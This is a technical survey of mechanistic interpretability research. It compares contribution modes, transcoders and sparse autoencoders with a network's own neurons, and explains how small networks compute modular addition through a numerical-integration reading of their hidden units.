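Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, presented at the ICLR conference, use contributions to find groups of hidden units that act together. Their method, CODEC, has three main steps:

1. Choose one number to explain, usually the network's highest logit for the image.
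2. Calculate every hidden unit's contribution to that number with integrated gradients, for many images.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the contributions from a small number of "modes", each of which is a weighted group of units.

They applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Each channel in this network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so they summed its contributions over all positions. The modes used only positive contributions.

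In every layer they examined, contributions were sparser than activations, with fewer channels accounting for most of the total, and the contributions became sparser with depth. Part of this difference probably arises because the activations are used for all 1,000 classes, whereas the contributions concern one logit, which many channels may hardly affect.

The modes found from contributions also matched the ImageNet classes better than modes found from activations, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues point out that the method never received the class labels, but it did receive the gradient of the highest logit, which depends on the class the network chose. Some of the match may therefore come from the later layers rather than the layer under study.

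Interventions provide a better test. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in two modes greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels when they were selected using contribution modes than when they were selected using activation modes. In the opposite test, Melander and colleagues kept only the selected channels, and the network then classified only the target class accurately. This preservation test is easier to pass than the ablation test, because a network that called every picture a black widow would also classify only black widows accurately.

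They also studied small three-layer models of the retina that predict how its output cells, the ganglion cells, respond to natural scenes. They used the modes to explain a number measuring how unusual the cells' combined response was. Some modes drove particular groups of cells at particular times. When several modes were active together, the visual pattern a cell was most sensitive to changed, for example from a bright centre with a dark surround to an oriented stripe. Earlier work found that the hidden units in these models correlate with recordings from real interneurons, so the modes suggest hypotheses that biologists could test.

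Results for a vision transformer were weaker, but they showed the difference between response and effect most clearly. Melander and colleagues analysed the vectors in its residual stream as well as its attention and feed-forward layers. In the residual stream, activation modes correlated with the classes more strongly than contribution modes did. Yet removing the activation modes in the deeper half of the model harmed other classes more than the target class. The most active dimensions may have carried information about a class while making the model less likely to predict it. In the feed-forward layers, removing contribution modes was more selective than removing activation modes, but any effect was limited because removing a whole feed-forward layer reduced performance by only about 10%.

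CODEC only approximates the contributions it starts from. In ResNet-50, the modes accounted for about 85% of the variance in the contributions, and they omit units that lower the chosen logit. Adding up each channel's contributions over the image also hides where they occurred. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far only timed the calculation of contributions. On Gemma-3n, which has 5.44 billion parameters, integrated gradients took about 8 seconds for an input of 128 tokens. The researchers left training the modes at that scale for future work.

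## Original neurons compared with learned sparse replacements

CODEC keeps a network's own hidden units and learns how to group them. Many researchers have instead trained a second network with new hidden units to replace them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the usual reason, that neurons tend to be polysemantic. The replacement also has one hidden layer, so it raises the same questions as the original, as well as whether its parts correspond to anything in the original.

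### How the replacements work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector y, such as the output of a feed-forward layer, and tries to reproduce it:

ŷ = D·ReLU(Ey + b) + d

The SAE has many more hidden units than y has entries. If they could all be active at once, the SAE could easily copy y, so training forces most of them to be zero. One method minimises the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on activity. Another, called TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A third, JumpReLU, sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that unit. Researchers call the hidden units "features", the rows of E "encoders" and the columns of D "decoders".

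A transcoder has the same form and the same restrictions, but it receives the vector x that enters the feed-forward layer and has to predict the vector y that leaves it:

ŷ = D·ReLU(Ex + b) + d

This is the formula for a one-hidden-layer network, with E in place of W and D in place of V. In the key-value reading, a transcoder gives the layer a larger set of new keys and values. An SAE trained on y provides new values but no new keys, because its encoders act on the layer's output, not its input.

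The layer's own hidden units do not appear in either objective. A transcoder feature could therefore copy a neuron, combine several neurons, or reduce the error without doing either.

### Two measures of error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how well a replacement reproduces the layer's output. It is the squared error, added up over many tokens, divided by the squared error of always guessing the average output:

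FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect copy scores 0, and a value above 1 is worse than guessing the average.

The other measure concerns the whole model's predictions. Researchers insert the replacement into the model and compare the new next-token probabilities q with the original ones p, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is 0 if the probabilities are unchanged.

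The two measures can rank replacements differently. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and one layer supplies their entire scores, 4 and 2. A replacement that supplies 3 and 1 has a squared error of 2 but leaves the probabilities at 88% and 12%, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. A replacement that supplies 4 and 3 has a squared error of 1 but changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%.

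### Original units on a benchmark for SAEs

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated a layer's own hidden units as SAE features and scored them with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They tested GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They also tested a version that kept only the ten most active units on each token, and a model with random weights.

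Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a few features to detect a property such as sentiment. In auto-interpretation, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Absorption measures how many features share a simple concept, such as words starting with "S". Spurious correlation removal tests whether different features carry two correlated properties, such as gender and profession. These are the scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

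| | SAE | Transcoder | Original units | Ten most active units | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (1 − FVU) | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

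In another test, RAVEL, researchers edit one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, and check whether its other attributes stay the same. With every method they almost always did, but the edit itself hardly ever worked. Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over the original units.

The random model makes that conclusion less secure. On auto-interpretation, the trained model's original units score only 0.031 above the random model, less than a third of the SAE's 0.103 advantage. Most of the gap between the original units and the SAE closes when only the ten most active units are counted, which suggests that neurons are hard to describe because of their weak activations. But those ten units do worse than the random model on sparse probing. The random model also beats the SAE on absorption, perhaps because a unit that doesn't represent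 anything specific cannot take over part of a concept.

Random units can score well because each word always enters the model as the same vector, which lets them respond consistently to certain words. Part of each score therefore reflects regularities in the text rather than anything the model learned. Similar scores may mean that neurons and SAE features are equally good, or that the tests are too coarse to tell them apart.

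Ye and colleagues also had one of the authors rate 50 features from each source, without knowing the source, based on the ten texts that activated each feature most. The rater judged that between 8 and 11 features from each source stood for a concept. Another 16 transcoder features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, compared with 6 of the original units. In total, the rater could interpret 27 transcoder features and 14 original units, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance even in samples this small. With only one rater, however, the result depends heavily on that person's standards. This rater found no pattern for 36 of the 50 original units, whereas Geva's annotators had found one for every key they examined.

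The last comparison tested whether the transcoder's features matched the model's original neurons. For each feature, Ye and colleagues looked for the neuron with the most similar value vector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only 527 of the 16,384 features (3.2%) had a match above 0.9, while 66% had none above 0.3. Many of the unmatched features still looked meaningful. The transcoder might have split neurons into simpler parts, or it might have learned features that the layer doesn't use, and the experiment could not distinguish these explanations.

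### The two directions of a gated neuron

A year later, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with transcoder features on the input side as well. This takes an extra step in current models, because each of their gated neurons has two incoming vectors, g and u, while a transcoder feature has one encoder vector.

When the gate is wide open, the neuron's activation s(g·x) × (u·x) is roughly (g·x)(u·x). The slope of this product with respect to x is

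(u·x) g + (g·x) u

If the two factors are about equal and both positive, the slope points along u + g. If u·x is negative but similar in size to the other factor, the slope points along u − g. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these directions the neuron's effective encoders and treat the positive and negative poles as two units with opposite outgoing vectors.

For example, let g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 8.6, and (3, −3) gives about −8.6. On (−3, −3) the gate is almost closed and the activation is only 0.4. So the neuron responds strongly along u + g and along g − u. The latter is the second effective encoder with its sign reversed. The approximation is poor for weak activations or when one factor is much larger than the other.

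### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron. They require a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Such a close match is practically impossible by chance, because two random vectors with 2,560 entries typically have a similarity of around 0.02.

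They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These results are for one series of Gemma 3 transcoders, each with 262,144 features per layer. A firing is one feature being active on one token.

| Model size | Share of features, one layer | Share of firings, one layer | Share of firings, first half | Share of firings, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
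| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

The single layer is two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last two columns average over all layers in each half, with a threshold of 0.7.

Neuron features are a minority of the features but produce about half of the firings in the later layers. Their share of firings rises steadily with model size at the single layer, but not in the averages with the stricter threshold. Their share of features rises partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoder stays the same size. Other model families vary more. In Qwen 3 1.7B, neuron features' share of firings fell from 26% in the first half to 14% in the second.

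These results are compatible with the earlier finding that most transcoder features have no matching neuron. Ye and colleagues counted features, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens weighed as much as one that fires constantly. In the single layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature fires about 11 times as often as the average other feature, even excluding features that never fired. The two studies also used different thresholds. In addition, layer 13 is only halfway through Gemma-2-2B, around the depth where neuron features start to become common in Gemma 3 4B.

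A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 strongest in the layer. This may partly explain why transcoder features are easier to describe. When Shabalin and Piotrowski asked a language model to tell features apart by their strongest activations, it did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons than with transcoder features.

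### The features without a matching neuron

If the other features described real parts of the layer, they should help predict how its output changes when its input changes slightly. The slopes of all outputs with respect to all inputs form a matrix called the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, this is the matrix VGW for the input's linear region. Each active transcoder feature adds the product of its decoder and encoder vectors to the transcoder's Jacobian, so researchers can calculate what any group of features contributes.

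In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. This gap is partly due to the definition of neuron features as those whose weights resemble the layer's. But the other features could still have combined to approximate the layer's Jacobian, and they did not. Even 0.3 is low. A transcoder can predict a layer's output fairly well and still respond very differently to small changes in the input.

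Retraining gave a more mixed result. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts and counted the features that appeared in both. With TopK and about a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The dictionary therefore had only about as many stable features as the layer has neuron poles (20,480). Many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting weights, which helps explain why they differed between runs.

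JumpReLU transcoders behaved differently. Of about 262,000 features, 67,000 reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features matched no neuron. The paper's abstract says that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer, which is too strong a summary of these runs. This exception matters because the Gemma 3 transcoders in the table above also use JumpReLU.

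The number of neuron features also depends on the encoders' starting weights. When the encoders started at neuron directions, 92% still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% when they started at random. The final training loss was about the same. Different encoders can evidently reach a similarly low loss, so resemblance to a neuron's weights is imperfect evidence that a feature has the same function as the neuron.

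### Prediction error and output error

Shabalin and Piotrowski also turned the original layer into a sparse replacement by keeping only its most active neuron poles on each token. For Gemma 3 4B, this alone worked badly, with an FVU above 1. After they trained one linear map to correct the reduced output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although their FVU was still much higher. Further corrections reduced the FVU without improving the KL divergence. They infer that some of what transcoders reproduce doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

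That inference is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards the neurons. The linear map was trained with a term for KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better. A fairer test would give the transcoders a similar correction.

### Where learned features do better

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared single neuron poles with single learned features on 113 classification tasks. The neuron poles did at least as well on average in all nine comparisons. For Gemma-2-2B they were well ahead, at 0.872 against 0.802, whereas Ye and colleagues had found the transcoder slightly ahead. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a different transcoder, separated the poles and chose the best layer for each task.

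Transcoders usually did better than neurons on tasks that involved bigrams (pairs of adjacent words). The researchers therefore built a larger test with 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security". A classifier had to distinguish text that contained the phrase from text that contained only one of its words. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the AUC was 0.988 with one transcoder feature and 0.891 with one neuron pole. It was 0.996 with eight features and 0.991 with eight poles.

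A unit can score this high without representing the phrase, because a neuron that responds most to something else can still respond slightly more to "social security" than to either word alone. The researchers checked whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. But the rate for transcoder features depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, it was 2.6% with a standard TopK transcoder and 21.7% with a variant trained to work at several dictionary sizes.

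The eight-unit scores suggest that the layer spreads information about a phrase over several neurons and that a transcoder collects it in one feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example in which three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B are active when the model translates the Russian word for "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-looking pieces of words such as "ted". One of the paper's transcoders has a feature whose high activations occur only on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' outgoing vectors reproduces this feature's decoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. In this case, the transcoder feature gives a clearer description than any of the neurons, and researchers can still trace it back to them.

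### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers want sparse features mainly so that they can trace circuits, which are sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis for this as SAE features, and introduces a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how completely a circuit accounts for the output. They found that with 10 to 100 active units per token, the published Gemma transcoders did better than neurons, but the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not.

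They also used neuron circuits to change a model's behaviour. Gemma 3 27B often expressed distress when users repeatedly rejected its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers traced the circuit, used a language model to select 41 neurons related to apology and distress, and multiplied those neurons' outgoing weights by −4. The share of conversations that a judge rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same to three decimal places.

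In another case, Feucht and colleagues had already traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a published transcoder that write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 had decoders close to a neuron's. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

The researchers regard the other 24 features as artefacts, because removing only those had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, so the 24 seem to matter once the 63 are gone, perhaps because they partly duplicate them. Removing one group at a time can miss such redundancy.

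### A language model with known parts

Nobody knows the true parts of an ordinary language model, which limits all of these comparisons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small model whose parts are much clearer. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 ReLU units, but only the eight most active can contribute on any token, so the layer's output is exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors.

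The units are also easy to describe. For example, one responds to planning verbs and another to loud noises. Descriptions of the sparse model's neurons scored 0.866 on a test where guessing would score 0.5. A model without the restriction scored 0.605 at the same prediction error and 0.667 at the same width, so having more neurons was not enough to make them readable. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the correct token's probability, and the median size of these circuits was 12. In one case, three neurons alone preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them still left about 90% of it, so the model evidently had other ways to reach the same answer.

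Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these layers. They gave each the correct number of features and allowed eight to be active, so both could in principle have found the true outgoing vectors. For each true vector, the researchers measured the cosine similarity of the closest learned one:

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.036 | 0.009 |
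| Similarity to true outgoing vectors | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| Similarity to true incoming vectors | – | 0.564 |

The transcoder did better on both counts, even though its task was harder, and the ranking held with other sparsity settings. The transcoder had to predict the layer's output from its input, while the SAE received the output itself. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having to reproduce the computation rules out features that are merely convenient for rebuilding the output.

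Yet even the transcoder recovered the true vectors only partially, although its error was below 1%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained a gated network to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The copy had the same design and number of neurons, and its FVU was only 0.023, but just 72.6% of the original neurons had a match. Training on ordinary text doesn't guarantee an exact match or a wide enough range of inputs, and recovering a network's weights from its function requires both.

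Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse layer to test how polysemantic neurons could arise. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, to imitate it. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each neuron in the smaller layer combined about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the smaller layer responded to unrelated patterns involving the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The weights of the neurons in the smaller layer also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

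Superposition predicts this pattern when a small layer has to reproduce the computation of a larger sparse one. But the smaller layer learned only by copying a layer that was already sparse. Ordinary language models learn from text, so the experiment cannot show whether their neurons become mixed in the same way.

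## A network for modular addition read as numerical integration

Korznikov and colleagues knew the parts of their sparse layer because they had built them in. A network trained on modular addition learns its parts during training, but researchers know exactly what function it should compute and can run the network on every possible input.

The task is to add two whole numbers a and b and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, written a + b mod p. Hours on a clock face work this way with p = 12. With p = 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. Each number has its own input and weights, so the inputs don't encode that 41 comes after 40. The output has 59 logits, one for each possible answer c, and there are only 59² = 3,481 pairs to test.

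Researchers began studying modular addition because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on the task and found from the weights that the networks turn addition into rotation about a circle (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

### Clocks and pizzas

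Suppose each number a sits on a circle at the angle ka, where k = 2πf/p and the frequency f is a whole number. Adding numbers then means adding their angles, and sums that differ by p land on the same point because adding p makes f full turns. The network can score each answer c by cos(k(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other answer.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 59 and f = 12, the correct answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by 5 scores 0.994, because 12 × 5 = 60 is only one more than 59. Trained networks use several frequencies. If frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 count equally, the correct answer scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 1.9.

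Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, distinguished two ways of getting these scores. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using identities such as cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb. The pizza algorithm averages the points, which requires no multiplication:

½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

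The midpoint lies in the direction k(a + b)/2, or exactly opposite if the factor in front is negative. This is half the angle needed, so the hidden layer has to double it. Doubling also removes the ambiguity, because opposite directions differ by half a turn and twice that is a full turn. The resulting scores are

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are close to zero.

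Both accounts use sines and cosines to describe what enters and leaves the hidden layer. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every input and confirmed that it doubled the angle. This check doesn't explain how the ReLU units do this together, which layer-wise analysis usually leaves unexplained.

### One frequency and one phase per unit

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap by studying a one-layer transformer with p = 59 and 512 hidden units. It was trained on 80% of the pairs and is correct on all of them. Its attention always passes on half of a's vector plus half of b's, which is a linear operation. The route around the feed-forward layer adds little to the logits, so the model is nearly a one-hidden-layer network.

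The weights of a typical unit follow cosine waves. Apart from an overall scale,

pre-activation = cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ) = 2·cos(k(a − b)/2)·cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)

outgoing weight for answer c = cos(kc + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ measure how far each wave is shifted. For most units, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and more than 98% of the variance in the outgoing weights. The input and output frequencies are almost always the same, and the model uses only frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Yip and colleagues also found that ψ is almost exactly 2φ, and that within each frequency the phases are spread around the whole circle.

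The 512 units therefore fall into four groups, and the units within a group differ mainly in their phase and overall size.

### From a sum over units to an area

Within a group, the factor 2·cos(k(a − b)/2) is the same for every unit and can be set aside. If it is positive, what remains of a unit's contribution to the logit for c is

h(φ) = ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ)

Yip and colleagues treat each unit as a rectangle whose height is h(φ) and whose width comes from the size of the unit's weights. The sum over the group is the total area of the rectangles, which approximates the area under the curve h from −π to π.

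To find that area, let θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ and δ = k(a + b − c). Then kc + 2φ = 2θ − δ, so we need the integral of ReLU(cos θ) × cos(2θ − δ) over a full turn. A cosine with its negative half cut off is a sum of pure waves:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½·cos θ + (2/(3π))·cos 2θ − (2/(15π))·cos 4θ + …

Over a full turn, the product of two cosines with different frequencies integrates to zero. Only the second harmonic, cos 2θ, has the same frequency as cos(2θ − δ), and their product integrates to π·cos δ. The area is therefore

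(2/(3π)) × π·cos δ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

which is the score the network needs. The angle doubles because cutting off half of a cosine creates a wave at twice the frequency. The doubled output phase picks out this wave, and the spread of phases cancels the others. If the factor set aside earlier is negative, the ReLU keeps the other half of the cosine. This shifts θ by half a turn and leaves cos 2θ unchanged, so the area is the same and the score contains the absolute value |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.

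Five units with evenly spaced phases are enough to see the cancellation. For a = b = 0 and the correct answer c = 0:

| Phase φ | Activation | Outgoing weight | Height of rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |

The heights add up to 0.5. Each rectangle is 2π/5 ≈ 1.257 wide, so the total area is about 0.628, compared with an exact value of 0.667.

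Two of the five units lower the score of the correct answer. Someone reading the hidden-unit contributions one by one might take these two for errors, but without them the area would be almost twice as large as it should be. The sum of the contributions is simple, but a single unit makes sense only as one sample of a curve. Geva and colleagues found the opposite in their language model, where many single entries were readable but their sum was not.

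### Proof as a test of the explanation

The integral is exact for infinitely many units, but a trained network has finitely many, with slightly irregular weights. To test whether their explanation applied to the real weights, Yip and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). In the general procedure, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers turn the explanation into a program that reads the weights and returns a guaranteed limit on how badly the model can perform. An explanation is better if the limit is tighter and the program needs less computation.

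Running the network on all 3,481 input pairs gives a perfect bound but requires no understanding of how it works. For this hidden layer, it means calculating 512 contributions to each of 59 logits for every pair, or about 105 million products. An explanation that captures real structure should make it possible to compute a bound with fewer operations.

Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two parts, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The linear part gives a multiple of cos θ, which contributes nothing to the integral. They bounded the error of the other part, where the curve is |cos θ| × cos(2θ − δ). Its slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance d from a unit's phase, the curve differs from the height of the unit's rectangle by at most 2d. The sum of these maximum differences, plus an allowance for ψ not being exactly 2φ, bounds the error for all inputs at once. The calculation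 goes through the units instead of the input pairs.

These are the errors as a percentage of the integral's average size. Guessing zero every time would give 100%.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Guaranteed limit, from the weights | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The limits are below 100%, so the explanation saves computation, but they are ten or more times larger than the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel. A loose limit is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, since a better proof might tighten it.

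The actual errors are surprisingly small given how unevenly the phases are spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054, which implies about 116 units. Their standard deviation is 0.049, so the spacing is about as uneven as random placement. If that many phases were random and all the rectangles equally wide, the typical error would be about a quarter of the integral's average size. The trained network's error is 5%, which suggests that its phases and widths compensate for one another in a way the proof doesn't use.

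The guarantee is also narrow. If the two parts of the ReLU are kept together, the limit on the error for frequency 12 rises to about 130%, which is worse than guessing zero, and the others rise to between 80% and 95%. The calculation leaves out the biases, the weaker frequencies and the route around the layer, so it doesn't prove that the model answers any question correctly. Gross and colleagues had tested the method on transformers without feed-forward layers and named the build-up of small unstructured errors as its main obstacle. Researchers have since applied the method to other group operations.

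Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more models with different random starts. Of the 151 models, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatches. In 78 of those 100, the doubled phase held closely at every frequency. They calculated error limits only for the 100 models, which had 358 frequency groups in total. The actual errors were small in 295 of the groups, where the median limit was about 47% of the integral's average size. The integration reading describes most of the models, but about a third didn't fully meet its first condition, matching frequencies.

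### The weaker second frequency

The pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the main model's logits, while the clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, explained 98%. When Yip and colleagues counted only the contribution of the |z|/2 part of the ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The pizza formula was incomplete because the other part of the ReLU, z/2, was supposed to contribute nothing but noticeably affected the logits.

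The cause is a second, weaker wave in each unit's incoming weights. It usually has twice the unit's main frequency and a phase of about 2φ + π. A unit with main frequency 12 also has a little of frequency 24. This second wave already has the doubled angle, so it can pass through the linear part of the ReLU and still match the outgoing weights. Summed over the phases, it adds a negative multiple of

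cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the correct answer's score where the pizza algorithm is weak. If the term is a quarter as strong as the main term, the factor multiplying cos(k(a + b − c)) ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1. The logits then look more like those of the clock algorithm, although the network never multiplies the coordinates of a and b. In the other models, about 84% of units had the same kind of second wave.

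*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. The team examined models that Zhong and colleagues had published, including one labelled a clock. For the units of one frequency, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the pre-activations, and the points formed the disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the distribution of phases was nearly identical for constant and learned attention. The paper's theorem rules out the clock only by assuming that each pre-activation is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. The case against the clock therefore rests on the experiments, which all used p = 59.

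### What the nonlinearity has to supply

According to the derivation, the ReLU matters because it creates a second harmonic. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in effect tested this directly in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with p = 23 and 512 hidden units, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z² or z⁴, but fell to about 4% with z or z³, which is chance level for 23 answers. This pattern is expected because |cos θ|, cos² θ and cos⁴ θ all contain a cos 2θ term, while cos θ and cos³ θ contain only odd harmonics.

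With z² as the activation, each unit's contribution can be written out in full. Apart from a common factor cos²(k(a − b)/2) and an overall scale, it is

cos(k(a + b − c)) + 2·cos(kc + 2φ) + cos(k(a + b + c) + 4φ)

The first term is the same for every unit in a frequency group. The other two depend on the phase and cancel if the doubled and quadrupled phases are balanced around the circle. He and colleagues describe this sum as a majority vote among noisy units. Yip and colleagues describe the same sum as an area, organised by curve instead of by unit. Unevenly spaced phases can give an accurate result because only certain multiples of them have to balance.

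The formula also predicts particular mistakes. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies are equally represented, the logits peak at the correct answer and have two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the correct peak is at 8 and the false peaks are at 6 and 10. The false peaks come from the factor that depends on a − b.

None of these results guarantees that training produces units with a single frequency. He and colleagues explain single-frequency units as the result of a competition within each unit, in which the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest, but their main proofs are for the z² activation and small starting weights. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with only one ReLU unit need not settle on one frequency. This doesn't contradict the findings in wide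 networks, but it means that single frequencies have to be checked.

### Square waves instead of cosines

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026), Swaroop reported weights with a different shape. He trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with p = 97 and 256 hidden units on 30% of the pairs, with separate incoming weights for a and b. The incoming weights of most units were close to a square wave, which jumps between one positive and one negative value. The outgoing weights still had the same main frequency, and their phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases. If the two input phases are equal, their sum is the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found.

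"Square" is somewhat exaggerated, since the waves in Swaroop's wider networks lie somewhere between a cosine and a square wave. An exact square wave has a third harmonic one third as strong as its main frequency and a fifth harmonic one fifth as strong. In these networks the ratios reached about 0.22 and 0.07.

The shape changes what a unit computes. If the incoming weights are exactly 1 or −1, the pre-activation is 2, 0 or −2, so the unit is on only when a and b both fall where its weights are positive. Such a unit works like a logical "and". Swaroop calculated the average contribution of one unit over all possible pairs of input phases, with cosine outgoing weights:

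square input weights: (2/π²)·cos(k(a + b − c))

cosine input weights: (4/(3π²))·cos(k(a + b − c))

In both cases the sum over units approximates an integral over two phases instead of one, and the result still peaks at the correct answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and summed phases gives the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as its width grows. The factor that depends on a − b disappears because the two phases vary independently. Yip and colleagues' network cannot avoid that factor in this way because its constant attention gives a and b the same phase.

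Swaroop also built networks from ideal waves with random phases. With 128 hidden units, square-wave input weights gave 79.7% accuracy and cosine input weights gave 74.8%. With 512 units, both exceeded 99.9%. Square waves therefore work slightly better in narrow ReLU networks, but the task doesn't require them.

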